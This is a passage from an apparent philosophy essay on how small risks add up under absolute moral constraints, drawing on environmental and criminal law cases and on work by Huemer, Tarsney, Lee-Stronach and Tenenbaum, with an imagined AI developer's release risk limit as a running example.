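Lawmakers often attach a duty to projects above a certain size or impact, which gives developers a reason to divide large projects into small ones. In the United States, the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 requires federal agencies to study major actions that would significantly affect the environment. From 1978, regulations by the White House Council on Environmental Quality barred agencies from breaking an action into small parts to avoid a finding of significance. Agencies also had to study "connected actions" together, for example when one couldn't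 go ahead without the other.

In *Thomas v. Peterson* (1985), a federal appeals court applied this to a logging road in an Idaho national forest. The Forest Service had assessed the road without the timber sales it was meant to serve. Nobody would have built the road without the sales, and the sales couldn't go ahead without the road, so the court required a joint assessment. Courts often ask whether each part has independent utility, meaning that it would be worth doing even if the other never happened. This test combines two of the criteria above, causal dependence and shared benefit.

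The American rules have loosened. The Council withdrew its regulations in April 2025, which left agencies with the statute, their own procedures and past court decisions. The next month, the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, about a proposed 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. A lower court had faulted the federal railway regulator for not studying the extra drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court held that the regulator didn't have to study projects separate in time or place from the railway, and that courts should defer to an agency's reasonable judgement about how far its review should extend.

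*Seven County* doesn't permit an agency to split its own project into parts. The wells and refineries would be other companies' projects, and the regulator had no authority over them, so the ruling fits the idea that foreseeing a risk isn't enough to make it part of your own total. But the ruling should make it harder to win a case against an agency that has defined a project too narrowly.

Under Californian law, a single project can include stages further in the future. The state's environmental rules define a project as the whole of an action, and the state supreme court applied this definition to later stages in *Laurel Heights* (1988). The University of California was moving research laboratories into part of a San Francisco building and expected to take over the rest later, but its environmental report covered only the first part. The court held that a report must cover a future expansion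 if the expansion is a reasonably foreseeable consequence of the first stage and is likely to change the project's scope, nature or environmental effects. The university couldn't leave out the expansion merely because it hadn't formally approved it.

The European Court of Justice has ruled on both deliberate splitting and thresholds that exempt small projects from assessment. In a 2004 case against Spain, it held that a government can't avoid assessing a long-distance railway by treating it as a succession of short sections. In a 1999 case against Ireland, national law required an assessment of peat extraction only above 50 hectares, although many smaller sites could together do serious damage. The court held that Ireland couldn't set thresholds by size alone and ignore this cumulative effect. The Irish case is closer to the developer's fifty separate releases because the damage could add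 up without anyone having divided a project.

Criminal courts have the opposite worry, because the prosecutor usually gains from splitting conduct into several offences, which can mean more punishment. In *In re Snow* (1887), prosecutors had divided one man's unlawful cohabitation with several wives into three periods and obtained a sentence for each. The US Supreme Court treated it as one continuing offence, since the same method would have allowed a charge for every week or day. In *Blockburger v. United States* (1932), the Court counted two drug sales to the same buyer as separate offences, even though the second came soon after the first, because each was a distinct transaction.

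When conduct endangers several people at once, the number of offences depends on what the statute forbids. Goldman argues that someone who kills two people with one shot commits two offences, and that a drunk driver who speeds on the wrong side of the road commits three. He also accepts that someone who throws one punch shouldn't be punished separately for battery and aggravated battery. By contrast, the US Supreme Court held in *Ladner v. United States* (1958) that a single shotgun blast that wounded two federal officers would be one assault under the statute, because Congress hadn't clearly said otherwise.

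The number of crimes a drunk driver commits in one crash depends on how each crime is defined. In *Wilkoff v. Superior Court* (1985), a drunk driver in California had injured several people in one crash. The state supreme court allowed only one count of felony drunk driving, because the forbidden act was the driving and she had done it once. Prosecutors may bring a separate count of vehicular manslaughter for each death, because that crime consists in killing someone. Anyone applying a constraint to risk must also decide what to count. A constraint that limits the danger to each person requires adding up the risks separately for each person, while one that limits the chance of a disaster requires adding them up across the whole series of acts.

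### A test for artificial splitting

Splitting is artificial when it brings acts under the limit without making anyone safer or serving some other good purpose. Someone judging a series of acts can check for artificial splitting in four steps.

1. List the other acts by the same agent that risk the same kind of harm, including those it can expect to do if it carries on as it is. Acts by its subsidiaries belong on the list, and so do acts that new owners have taken over from old ones.

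2. Ask whether the agent would have divided the work in this way if there were no limit. Ambulance runs are separate because emergencies happen separately. The only thing the man with 220 guns gains from the division is a smaller number for each shot.

3. Imagine the agent doing everything on the list at once. If the danger and the benefits would be much the same, and the agent would lose no real opportunity to learn or stop, apply the limit to the total.

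4. Ask whether each act would be worth its own risk if the agent cancelled the others. If it wouldn't, count the risk of everything needed to produce the benefit.

The second and fourth steps also help identify acts that have been grouped artificially. If the acts arose separately, and each is worth its risk without the others, a critic needs a better reason for counting them as one than their large total risk.

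Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the imagined developer has a model with a 4% risk of catastrophe, so its 1% limit forbids releasing it. The developer decides to launch the model in ten regions, one after another, with an independent 0.4% risk each time. The total risk is 3.9%. Unless the developer would halt the launch after a warning sign in an early region, this is artificial splitting, and the developer should apply the limit to all ten launches together.

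The fifty releases are different because the developer finishes its models at separate times, each release has its own benefits, and the developer can learn something from each before the next. It hasn't artificially split one release into fifty, but the total risk is still far above what its rule allows for a single release.

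## When each act is permitted but the series is forbidden

Critics of absolutism think the imagined developer's rule would give conflicting verdicts even if the limit were not 1%, because any risk limit will sometimes forbid what it also permits or even requires. Jackson and Smith gave the best-known version of this argument, using a case about two skiers.

### The two skiers

In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney retells the case of two skiers heading down a mountain on different paths. Each will set off an avalanche that kills a different group of ten people unless you shoot him dead first. Your moral theory requires you to kill a deliberate attacker to save his victims, but it absolutely forbids killing someone who endangers others by accident. You can't tell whether either skier knows he will set off an avalanche.

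Suppose your theory sets a risk limit of 10%, and each skier has an independent 9% chance of being innocent (both figures are invented). The objection has four steps.

1. Shooting the first skier carries a 9% risk of killing an innocent person. This is under the limit, and the shot will save ten people, so you ought to take it.
2. The same goes for the second skier, whatever you do about the first.
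3. If you ought to do each of two things, you ought to do both.
4. The chance that at least one skier is innocent is 1 − 0.91², or 17.2%. This is over the limit, so you must not shoot both.

Your theory therefore requires you to do something that it absolutely forbids. Lee-Stronach (2018) reports in his doctoral thesis, *Morality Under Risk*, that Jackson and Smith called this an "especially implausible kind of moral dilemma". If you spare a skier, ten people die whom your theory required you to save. The developer is in an easier position, because nobody requires it to release anything.

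The limit seems to apply to shooting both skiers even if that is two acts rather than one. Suppose you could kill both with a single bullet. That certainly looks like one act, and its risk is 17.2%, so the limit forbids it. It would be strange if using a second bullet made it permissible to kill the same two people on the same evidence.

Huemer objects to the case for a different reason. Many absolutists, including Anscombe and Nozick, wouldn't accept that it is wrong to kill an innocent person who threatens others' lives, so he prefers to discuss criminal trials. Lee-Stronach's thesis avoids this dispute by using the example of a doctor who believes she must never harm a patient. Two patients need treatment, and whichever drug she chooses has a small chance of harming the person who takes it. The risk from each treatment is under her limit but the combined risk is over it, so she faces the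 same dilemma without having to shoot anyone.

### Why the acts have to be independent

Agglomeration fails for acts that interact, like taking the two medicines. Huemer's own example is Susan, who can defuse a bomb by cutting either the red wire or the blue one. She may cut either wire, but she may not cut both, because then the bomb would explode.

Huemer therefore adds a condition to the principle, which he calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". If it is appropriate to do A whether or not you do B, and appropriate to do B whether or not you do A, then it is appropriate to do both. Susan isn't a counterexample, because once she has cut the blue wire she must leave the red one alone. Huemer uses "appropriate" to cover both what is permissible and what is best, so the principle applies to the developer, who may release each model, as well as to you on the mountain. Under a matching principle,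 two independently wrong acts don't make a right, and the donor with the two struggling artists violates it.

The two shots meet Huemer's condition if the risk limit applies to each shot separately, because killing the first skier doesn't make the second any likelier to be innocent. A defender of risk limits could still say that the first shot uses up some of the risk you may impose, so that the second is permissible only if you haven't taken the first, but that would be a limit on the whole sequence. Anyone who keeps a separate limit for each act has to say that each shot is permissible whether or not you take the other, but that taking both is forbidden.

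### Lee-Stronach's proof

In his article, Lee-Stronach sets out to prove that every rule of this kind goes wrong, since an example can show only that one rule does. If the weekly risk to the child in his example were 0.1%, the total risk would pass a 5% limit in week 52 (both figures are invented).

The proof concerns theories that absolutely forbid some acts solely because of their prospects, without comparing them with the alternatives. An act's prospect is the set of its possible outcomes together with their probabilities. Lee-Stronach asks whether such a theory can meet four conditions that both sides of the debate seem to accept:

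- **Guidance.** Every act with any moral significance is either permissible or impermissible.
- **Permissible risk.** Some acts are permissible even though they might violate a constraint.
- **Impermissible risk.** Some acts are absolutely forbidden even though they aren't certain to violate a constraint.
- **Equal treatment.** Morally equivalent acts in morally equivalent situations get the same verdict.

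A moral theory that meets the guidance condition can't permit some risky acts and absolutely forbid others based only on their prospects. Such a theory would need a cutoff between permissible and forbidden prospects. If an agent takes many permissible risks, and none of them changes the moral features of the others, they are all permissible together. Describing them as one course of action doesn't alter what the agent does, so the course of action is permissible too. But with enough risks, its prospect lies beyond the cutoff, so it is also absolutely forbidden. The guidance condition rules out the same course of action being both permissible and impermissible.

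The cutoff could be a probability, an expected number of deaths, or some measure of how widely the possible outcomes vary. The developer can't avoid the conflict by lowering its 1% limit to 0.01%, or by limiting expected deaths per release instead, because a longer series of releases would still cause it.

The proof needs more than the four conditions, as Lee-Stronach says in a note and in his appendix. It assumes what he calls moral separability, which means that an act's moral features contribute the same amount whatever other features accompany them. It also assumes that a series has no moral features beyond those of its parts. A defender of risk limits has good reason to dispute this second assumption, though it may look like a technicality.

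Lee-Stronach defines acts as morally equivalent when they are equally permissible in every situation, so hardly anyone could reject the equal-treatment condition on its own. The proof depends mainly on the assumption about series, which makes fifty small risks equivalent to one course of action with a large risk. Someone who thinks a series can have moral features of its own will reject that assumption. Lee-Stronach acknowledges this reply and attributes it to Tenenbaum, who defends giving a series a different verdict from its parts. One could also avoid the conflict by letting the limit vary with the situation. Lee-Stronach warns that this, like insisting on one level of description, could look like a way to dodge the proof.

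A further result applies even to a single choice. Suppose the developer discovers a fault in a model already in use, and its only options are to leave the model running, with a 4% risk of catastrophe, or to shut it down, with a 2% risk. A 1% limit that ignores alternatives forbids both. Yet if the options are otherwise equally good, the developer should obviously choose the 2% risk. Lee-Stronach proves that no theory of this kind can always permit the less wrongful of two otherwise equal options while meeting the conditions on guidance and risk.

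### Small risks for small benefits

People who reject risk limits may still face a problem about repetition. Dougherty (2013) argues in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance* that two common beliefs are inconsistent. One is that you may not cure other people's headaches instead of saving someone's life, however many headaches you could cure. The other is that you may expose a person to a negligible risk of death to give that same person a small benefit, such as a lift to the airport.

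Dougherty imagines a man who has swallowed poison. If you do nothing, the man will have a headache and then die. You can bring him only one of two antidotes. The reliable one is certain to save his life but won't help his headache. The chancy one will almost certainly save his life and help his headache, but there is a 1 in a billion chance that it does nothing and he dies. Dougherty invites readers who think this risk is too high to make it smaller.

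Dougherty argues that if you may bring the chancy antidote once, you may bring it to a different patient the next day, and to any number of patients in turn. In a long enough series, it is nearly certain that about one patient in every billion will die and the rest will lose their headaches. The chance of at least one death is about 63% with a billion patients and over 99% with five billion. Dougherty adds that if it is wrong to bring about a particular pattern of benefits and deaths, it is also wrong to make that pattern nearly certain. So if the whole series is permissible, you may let some people die to cure the headaches of many others, which contradicts the first belief.

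Alastair Norcross used a similar argument in 1998 to show that enough headaches can outweigh a death. He relied on comparisons of better and worse outcomes, which many of his opponents reject as a basis for ethics. Dougherty's version uses only claims about what is permissible. He doesn't say which of the two beliefs we should give up.

The natural premise to attack is that permission extends to the whole series. Derek Parfit thought we shouldn't ignore a very small chance when we will take it a very large number of times. Dougherty replies with the example of leaving home unsure whether you turned off the gas. Whether you should go back today depends on today's risk and inconvenience, not on last week's risks. Likewise, if an antidote affects only one patient, whether you may bring it depends only on its effects on that patient.

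He contrasts this with a lifeboat whose chance of sinking doubles with each child who boards, starting at 1 in 100 million with one child aboard. If the greatest acceptable risk is 1 in 30 million, two children may board but a third may not, because the third would raise the risk to 1 in 25 million. The earlier choices matter here because, unlike in the antidote case, they change the danger to the next child.

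### Accepting that permissions don't add up

Kirkpatrick (2017), in *Permissibility and the Aggregation of Risks*, replies that Dougherty's premise is ambiguous. "You may bring the chancy antidote to every patient" could mean either of two things:

- You may treat patient 1 this way, and you may treat patient 2 this way, and so on.
- You may do all of the following: treat patient 1 this way, and patient 2, and so on.

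On the first reading, each act has a separate permission, while on the second, a single permission covers the whole series. Dougherty's defence of the premise supports the separate permissions, but his conclusion requires the single one. Kirkpatrick argues that the two common beliefs are consistent once we distinguish these readings. Sayid Bnefsi also argues against Dougherty in *Great Risks from Small Benefits Grow* (2021).

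Acts that are permitted separately are often not permitted together. Kirkpatrick credits a reviewer with the example of two harmless acts that would break a promise only if you did both. If you promised your neighbours not to hold parties on both Friday and Saturday, for instance, you may hold either party but not both. On risk, he points out that if each shot has a 1 in 4 chance of seriously harming its target, firing at two people rather than one nearly doubles the chance of causing serious harm, to 7 in 16.

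But the promise resembles Susan's wires more than the antidotes. After Friday's party, Saturday's is wrong, so whether each party is permissible depends on whether you hold the other. If Dougherty is right about what makes each antidote permissible, you may bring it no matter how many you have already brought. Kirkpatrick's distinction shows that permission for the whole series doesn't follow logically from permission for each act, but it gives no reason to think that acts this independent can be wrong together.

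If each act is permitted but the series is forbidden, the ban on the series is hard to obey. Suppose you bring the chancy antidote to one patient after another. You never have to switch to the reliable antidote, because each visit is permissible whatever came before it. You can therefore complete the forbidden series without making a forbidden choice. The ban could still guide a hospital that orders all the doses at once, but then the hospital would be allowed to buy the antidotes one at a time and not in bulk, which is as odd as the rule about bullets.

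Giving up agglomeration is easiest when the acts are optional. The developer can avoid the forbidden series by making fewer releases, though a separate limit on each release doesn't determine how many are too many. You don't have that option on the mountain, because your theory requires both shots.

### Weighing a violation by its probability

Huemer would replace the limit with finite weights multiplied by probability. Suppose, for illustration, that killing an innocent person counts as much as failing to prevent 100 deaths. A 9% chance of killing an innocent person then counts as 9 deaths, and the shot saves 10 people, so you should shoot. Shooting both skiers counts as 18 deaths and saves 20 people, so you should shoot both. The verdicts agree because expected violations add up exactly, whereas the chance of at least one violation does not.

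Using a finite weight removes the contradiction, but it also removes the absolute prohibition. With a weight of 100, you may knowingly kill one innocent person to save 101 others. Huemer accepts this and says it is unclear what evidence favours absolutism over a moderate view that gives rights great but limited importance. Tarsney thinks the approach gives up most of what made constraints distinctive. Lee-Stronach proves that if the value of doing good keeps adding up, enough of it will outweigh any finite weight on the other side.

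An enormous weight would keep us close to absolutism, but it would also forbid the ambulance driver from ever going out to save one patient. If the weight is a million deaths, the driver's 1 in 100,000 chance of killing someone on each trip counts as 10 deaths. An infinite weight is worse. Tarsney notes that any chance of a violation would then count as infinitely bad, and that if every option also has some chance of fulfilling an infinitely important duty, the sums have no defined answer.

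So the weight has to be low enough to allow the small risks of ordinary life, and that same weight determines how large the benefits must be to justify a violation that is certain to occur. People who think this threshold is too low can't raise it without also making small risks harder to justify.

### Comparing an act with its alternatives

Lee-Stronach tries to keep the prohibition by dropping the idea that an act's own prospect settles whether it is absolutely forbidden. He thinks few real absolutists hold that idea. In his thesis, he points out that Anscombe condemned the bombing of Nagasaki partly because President Truman had disregarded the chance of a negotiated peace, which is a fact about the alternatives to the bombing. This reading is disputable because Anscombe also wrote that we must accept total destruction rather than commit any sin.

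The stricter of his two rules ranks acts by expected rightness and breaks ties by how much good they do. In a case from his thesis, thirty patients each have a 90% chance of responding well to drug A and a 10% chance of responding well to drug B, and the wrong drug will harm a patient. If the doctor gives everyone drug A, the chance that she harms at least one person is about 96%, and every other combination of drugs is riskier. Patrick Hawley had proposed eliminating every option over the limit and choosing among the rest, but if she has to treat all thirty patients, a limit on the total risk rules out every option. Under a rule that compares her options, she should give everyone drug A.

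This rule also treats a series consistently, because minimising expected wrongdoing in each of several independent choices minimises it across all of them. But it is very strict. Lee-Stronach acknowledges that under this rule even the slightest prospect of doing right defeats a certainty of doing good. If the developer could avoid all risk of catastrophe by releasing nothing, the rule would forbid even a release with a risk of 1 in a billion. The rule does meet the condition that some risks are permissible, but only because an agent sometimes has no safer option. This comes close to the paralysis objection, although the rule always leaves the agent something it may do.

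The more lenient rule maximises expected moral value but limits how much doing good can count against doing right. Suppose a violation that is certain to happen counts for 100, and the competing benefits can never count for more than 50 in total (both figures are invented). No amount of good can then justify a certain violation, but benefits can justify a small risk of one. A release with benefits worth 1 and a 0.1% risk of a violation is permissible, because the risk counts for only 0.1.

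Now consider a thousand such releases. Their combined benefits can't count for more than 50, but the expected harm is 100, so the series fails even though each release passes easily on its own. Lee-Stronach could answer that the releases aren't independent, because the benefits already achieved make later releases worth less. But then we have to know which earlier benefits to count, which again raises the question of the unit of assessment. He makes a similar point in his thesis about the version he developed with Seth Lazar, which avoids the problem provided there is a principled account of whether to evaluate single acts or sequences.

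Both rules also need a reason for treating benefits so unusually. Lee-Stronach's reason is that the moral value of doing good can depend on not doing wrong. If you torture a child to make others happy, for example, their happiness may count little or not at all in your favor. Lee-Stronach finds this idea in Kant, for whom a good will is the condition of every other good, and in Frances Kamm's work on how one moral feature can change the importance of another.

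That seems reasonable to say about someone who has actually tortured a child, but it is less convincing when an agent only risks a violation and nobody is harmed. It also doesn't explain why the thousandth patient's cure should matter less because 999 others recovered, a difficulty Lee-Stronach raises himself. He has shown that a theory can forbid certain violations absolutely and still give consistent verdicts about risk. The strict rule does this by forbidding almost any avoidable risk, and the lenient rule does it by making the value of a benefit depend on what else the agent has done.

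### Tarsney's limit and the single choice

Tarsney keeps the risk limit and uses a principle called stochastic dominance to try to answer the complaint that any particular figure is arbitrary. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level. For example, one ticket might pay $1 if a fair coin lands heads, and another $2 if it lands tails. The tails ticket pays nothing on heads, but it gives you the same chance of winning at least $1 and a better chance of winning $2, so choosing the heads ticket seems hard to justify.

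He applies this to a man who has tickets to a big game but may have promised to help his friend Petunia paint her house. Keeping a promise ranks above every ordinary good, and breaking one ranks below every ordinary bad. If the man made no promise, going to the game is worth 20 to him and painting is worth 5. The table shows the chance that each option turns out at least as well as each of three results.

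| At least as good as | Painting, if a promise is 50% likely | Game, if a promise is 50% likely | Painting, if a promise is 49% likely | Game, if a promise is 49% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painting without having promised | 100% | 50% | 100% | 51% |
| Going to the game without having promised | 50% | 50% | 49% | 51% |
| Keeping a promise | 50% | 0% | 49% | 0% |

At 50%, painting is at least as good a bet in every row, so he ought to paint. At 49%, the game has a slightly better chance of turning out at least as well as a game without a promise, so painting no longer dominates. The 50% limit therefore follows from the ranking, and nobody has to choose it. The limit changes if he is unsure how much he would enjoy the game. It drops to 40% if there is a one in three chance that his team loses and he has a miserable time.

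For serious constraints, these limits are far too lax. Tarsney agrees that a judge shouldn't stop worrying about punishing an innocent defendant just because the chance of innocence is only 49%. He regards dominance as a minimum requirement that stricter principles could supplement, and he reports that it becomes more demanding when the agent is uncertain about many other things relevant to the choice. In the simple case, the argument also works only if keeping a promise is supremely good and breaking one is supremely bad. If keeping the promise were worth only 5, painting would dominate only if the promise were certain.

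Even a principled limit on risk can permit each act in a series but forbid the series as a whole. If two skiers each have an independent 49% chance of being innocent, the chance that at least one is innocent is 74%. Tarsney answers that a theory of constraints should assess only single choices, by their prospects. Whether a series is permitted then depends on the choices in it, so if you may shoot each skier, you may shoot both. He argues that constraints are moment-relative, so you may not tell a lie now even to stop yourself from telling five equally bad lies later. He concludes from this that the theory never compares whole series of choices.

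This argument doesn't show that a ban on trading violations also rules out adding up risks. A theory can forbid such trades and still count the total risk, as it should for the gunman with 220 guns.

Tarsney also has to account for the single bullet. He says that someone who can shoot the skiers separately still makes two choices, even if he carries out both with one movement. He compares this to a machine with four buttons. The first tells a friend a white lie, the second steals $1,000 from a corporation for charity, the third does both and the fourth does neither. Someone who presses the third button settles two separate moral questions. Tarsney tentatively suggests counting choices by how many things the agent can control independently.

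But if you must either kill both skiers with one bullet or spare both, you face a single decision, and its risk is over the limit. You may therefore fire the bullet only if you could have killed them one at a time. Similarly, the developer with a 4% model may launch in all ten regions at once if it can launch in each separately, at 0.4% each, but not if it can only launch worldwide, even though the danger is practically the same.

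Tarsney accepts this drawback because he thinks absolutists will have to draw an implausible line somewhere. He argues for this with a chain of cases.

1. An agent may run a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others.
2. A thousand agents may each do this separately, though it is then almost certain that someone innocent will die.
3. One agent may do it a thousand times over her life.
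4. She may do it a thousand times at once, by pressing a thousand buttons (Tarsney makes her a thousand-fingered alien).
5. She may press one master button that has the same effect as all the others.
6. She may press the master button when it is the only button.
7. She may press it when the risks are linked so that exactly ten innocent people will die.
8. She may press it when she knows their names.

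By the end, she may knowingly kill ten innocent people to save 10,000. Someone who weighs violations by their probability can accept that conclusion, but an absolutist has to stop earlier. A limit on her total risk would keep her from repeating the risk a thousand times. Tarsney objects that this limit might forbid her a risk that someone else may take, only because she has already taken more risk in her lifetime. He would rather stop when the master button becomes the only button, though that change makes no difference to the people in danger.

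## Ways to stop small risks from adding up

Releases that each stay within a limit can break it together only if their small risks combine into one large risk that matters morally. Several philosophers deny that the risks combine this way. They accept the arithmetic but argue that the total is a risk to nobody in particular, or that a constraint shouldn't depend on probabilities. If they are right, the imagined developer can check its releases one at a time without having to decide which ones belong together.

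### Claims belong to individuals

In *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty* (2008), Aboodi, Borer and Enoch reply to Jackson and Smith's case of the two skiers. They argue that a risk limit avoids the dilemma if the constraint rests on what each individual is entitled to object to. Each skier's 9% chance of being innocent is under the 10% limit, so neither can object to the shot aimed at him. The chance that at least one of them is innocent is 17.2%, which is over the limit, but there is no additional person who could object to that combined risk, so you may shoot both.

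This also avoids Tarsney's difficulty with the single bullet. Whether you fire once or twice, each skier has the same 9% chance of being wrongly killed.

The view also fits most people's willingness to accept courts that will sometimes punish the innocent. Tenenbaum, who agrees with this much, points out that we wouldn't trade our system for one that deliberately punished Jane, who is almost certainly innocent, even if that reduced wrongful convictions. It seems to matter whether a risk is spread over many people or concentrated on one.

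Only people who think that constraints come from the claims of possible victims can give this reply. Someone might instead think that killing the innocent is wrong because of what it makes of the killer. On that view, the combined risk matters because if you shoot both skiers, you are one person with a 17.2% chance of having killed an innocent person.

Huemer tests the view with the case of Joe, a soldier who is fighting a just war and can end it in any of three ways. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being a non-combatant. He can bomb a building with 500 people in it, who are either all non-combatants (a 10% chance) or all combatants. Or he can have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a nuclear missile, killing a million non-combatants. Each tactic would save many times more people than it killed.

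| Tactic | Highest risk to any one person of being wrongly killed | Chance that someone is wrongly killed | Expected number wrongly killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot the brother | 10.1% | 10.1% | 0.1 |
| Bomb the building | 10% | 10% | 50 |
| Destroy a random city | 10% | 100% | 1,000,000 |

A 10% limit on the risk anyone may face would forbid Joe to shoot the brother but allow him to destroy a city with the missile. If those were his only two ways to end the war, he would have to choose the missile to stay within the limit. Changing the 10% figure doesn't help, since Huemer can adjust the number of cities to match.

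A defender could answer that individual claims aren't the whole of morality, and that Joe has other reasons not to kill a million people. If those reasons forbid the missile whatever its benefits, they amount to a second constraint that adds up harm across people, and this constraint will permit some acts individually but forbid them together. If the reasons are only weighed against the missile's benefits, the benefits outweigh them, because Huemer stipulates that the missile saves many times more lives than it takes.

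Martin Smith discusses a less violent example from David McCarthy. A man can dump a toxic chemical in a pond or a river. Dumping it in the pond, which he shares with one neighbour, gives that neighbour a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm. Dumping it in the river gives each of the million people living downstream an independent 1 in a million chance of harm. If a risk violates someone's rights only when it exceeds a limit set between those two figures, then only dumping in the pond violates anyone's rights, even though dumping in the river has about a 63% chance of harming somebody.

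McCarthy drops the limit and holds that every imposed risk, however small, infringes a right. The river then involves a million infringements and the pond only one. This doesn't forbid everything, because he allows a good enough reason to justify an infringement. Smith objects that this makes rights too easy to override. Making toast slightly raises the chance of a fire that kills the neighbours, and if it infringes their rights, then wanting toast rather than bread has to be a good enough reason to infringe a right.

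Tenenbaum's virus example shows the problem for individual claims in its most extreme form. The virus passes rapidly from host to host until it reaches the one person who isn't immune at that moment, so the drive for running shoes is almost certain to kill somebody. Yet each person's risk is only about 1 in 7 billion, and if the drive imposed that risk only on your personal trainer, you could go without hesitation.

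Tenenbaum thinks the reply fails here because it treats risk as a separate kind of wrong, when the reason to object to a risk is the harm it may cause. If the virus kills, it kills a particular person, who has a claim against the driver. The driver could foresee that there would be such a person, so not knowing who it would be is no excuse. A defender could insist that the claim must belong to someone identifiable before the drive, but that would permit a trip for shoes that will kill someone. Tenenbaum suspects that it would be wrong to release the virus even to turn a runaway trolley away from one person.

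All these cases spread the danger over many people. Huemer notes that the reply also fails when two acts endanger the same person, since each can fall just under her limit while together they exceed it. He allows that this may seem less troubling, because such cases are rarer than those in which each act endangers someone new. But they are the normal case for a global catastrophe, because every release by the developer threatens the same population. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, each person's risk equals the total for the series and passes the limit at the eleventh release. Each person then has a complaint about the total, so there is no need to imagine a combined person who has it.

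Oddly, the view would also permit some catastrophes that kill only part of the population. Suppose a release was certain to kill one in 200 of the world's eight billion people, chosen at random. Forty million people would die, but each person's risk would be 0.5%, which is under the developer's 1% limit.

### Knowing instead of calculating

In a different reply, Yoaav Isaacs proposed in 2014 that defenders of constraints should define what an agent ought to do in terms of what the agent knows, rather than probabilities. Tenenbaum agrees that knowledge suits constraints better than probability does, but he objects to writing it into the rules themselves. If the rule were to cook a vegetarian meal when you know that your guest is vegetarian, a meat lover could comply by not asking. Tenenbaum thinks the rule is simply to cook a vegetarian meal for a vegetarian guest. If you aren't sure whether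 she is vegetarian, you have to find out, and once she has told you, there is no point in questioning her friends.

On Tenenbaum's view, knowledge matters because constraints govern what people do intentionally, and people can usually do something intentionally only if they know they can do it. He uses this to answer the worry that an absolute duty to keep promises would forbid everything. Suppose a man has promised his wife to do something and, through no fault of his own, can't remember what. He might buy yogurt in case that was what he promised, but he can't intentionally keep his promise, so that duty no longer applies to him, though he may still owe her an apology.

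A rule might permit killing a culpable attacker in self-defence and absolutely forbid all other killing. When you face two people, you may then kill only those you know to be culpable attackers. The rule has no cutoff, such as 10%, that two smaller risks could together exceed. You can't tell whether either of the two skiers means any harm, so the rule would forbid both shots, which is harsh on the twenty people below but consistent.

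One objection is that knowledge seems too crude a standard, because what we may do can change with the stakes even when the evidence stays the same. Tenenbaum imagines charging children to pet a llama called Larry. Laura hates being spat on, but you know that Larry doesn't spit, so you let her pet him. Then a friend tells you that Laura is so allergic to llama saliva that it would leave her in agony for the rest of her life. You have learned nothing new about Larry, yet it now seems wrong to let her near him. The natural explanation is that there was always a small chance he would spit, and that this chance now matters more.

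Tenenbaum replies that you may no longer know that Larry won't spit. Some philosophers think it is harder to know something when more depends on it, and others explain in different ways why people stop claiming to know as the stakes rise. Tenenbaum leaves this dispute open and says only that anyone who thinks Laura should stay away will probably also hesitate to say that Larry definitely won't spit.

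Tenenbaum himself raises the harder objection to his view. A soldier goes to war resolved to kill only culpable aggressors, and each time he fires, he knows that his target is one. But he knows that the longer the war lasts, the more likely he is to make a mistake. Suppose each identification has a 1 in 500 chance of being wrong and he fires at 400 people (both figures are invented). The chance of at least one mistake is about 55%. He can't claim to know that everyone he shot was an aggressor, even if he knew it about each person when he fired.

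If the soldier considers the whole war before enlisting, he will conclude that he doesn't know he will kill only aggressors, so the rule forbids him to enlist. If he decides one day at a time, he never does anything the rule forbids. Whether he may fight would then depend on whether he thinks about the whole war, and Tenenbaum calls that dependence absurd.

One could try to avoid this problem by denying that the soldier knows anything about the individual targets. But if a 1 in 500 chance of error is enough to rule out knowledge, people know much less than they think, and a constraint that requires knowledge forbids much more than it seemed to.

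Tenenbaum instead accepts that a series can be wrong even though every act in it is permissible. He compares the war to cycling. Someone who cycles to a concert through careless traffic may reasonably decide that the risk is worth the convenience. A week later she gets a job at the concert hall and faces ten years of the same ride. Each trip is as safe and convenient as the first, but she can sensibly decide not to cycle to work and still make an occasional exception. Standard decision theory counts this combination of choices as irrational if the risks are independent and the rides are equally valuable. Tenenbaum thinks the theory is at fault because it can't accommodate a vague aim such as avoiding serious danger over the years.

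Like the lift operator who brings his dog, the soldier can't then excuse himself by refusing to look ahead. He has to justify fighting the war as well as each shot. This is reasonable, but it means no longer trying to stop the risks from adding up. Replacing probability with knowledge removed the conflict between two shots, but the conflict returned with 400 shots.

The same thing happens with acts that the agent knows to be somewhat dangerous. Tenenbaum needs rules for these, so he suggests that you may impose trivial risks for small benefits but endanger someone's life only for a very significant good. He means these to be different kinds of act, with no exact probability dividing them. But enough trivial risks can add up to endangering someone, as they did in the lift.

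### Treating tiny probabilities as zero

People routinely ignore very unlikely disasters, and it would be hard to get through a day otherwise. If it is reasonable to treat a small enough risk as zero, then perhaps a thousand such risks also add up to zero.

Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, develops a version of this idea, building on a proposal by Lee-Stronach. Suppose no number of headaches matters as much as one life. Each option gets two scores, one for expected deaths and one for expected headaches, and the headaches count only if the options are tied on deaths. This has an advantage over calling death infinitely bad, which would make a drug with a 20% chance of killing the patient and one with a 1% chance both infinitely bad. A doctor who compares expected deaths must give the safer drug.

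Keeping two scores would still forbid some ordinary acts, though. A short drive to fetch painkillers for a friend might have a 1 in 10 million chance of killing someone. If staying at home carries no such risk, the agent must stay there and leave the friend with her headache. So Smith adds a cutoff below which the agent may ignore a risk but doesn't have to. If the cutoff is 1 in 5 million, the agent may drop the fatal accident from the calculation, and the drive is then permissible because it relieves a headache and scores zero for deaths. Lee-Stronach thinks the cutoff can move with the stakes and with how much time the agent has to decide.

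This doesn't yet help with a series of risks. If the driver considers each trip separately, she can make any number of them. But if she plans three at once, the chance of a death is 3 in 10 million, which is above the cutoff, and the friend's headaches no longer count. The cutoff works just like the developer's risk limit, but at a much lower level. Parfit's warning against ignoring a small risk that one will take many times also applies here.

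A second difficulty arises even for a single act. Smith imagines a pile of 10 million identical pills, one of them poisoned and the rest painkillers. The chance of giving a friend the poisoned pill is 1 in 10 million, so you may ignore it and hand her a pill. Suppose instead that ten of the pills are poisoned. The chance of poisoning her is then 1 in a million, five times the cutoff, so you apparently may not ignore it. But you could also describe this as ten separate possibilities, one for each poisoned pill, each with a chance of 1 in 10 million. If you ignore each of these possibilities, you end up ignoring the whole risk.

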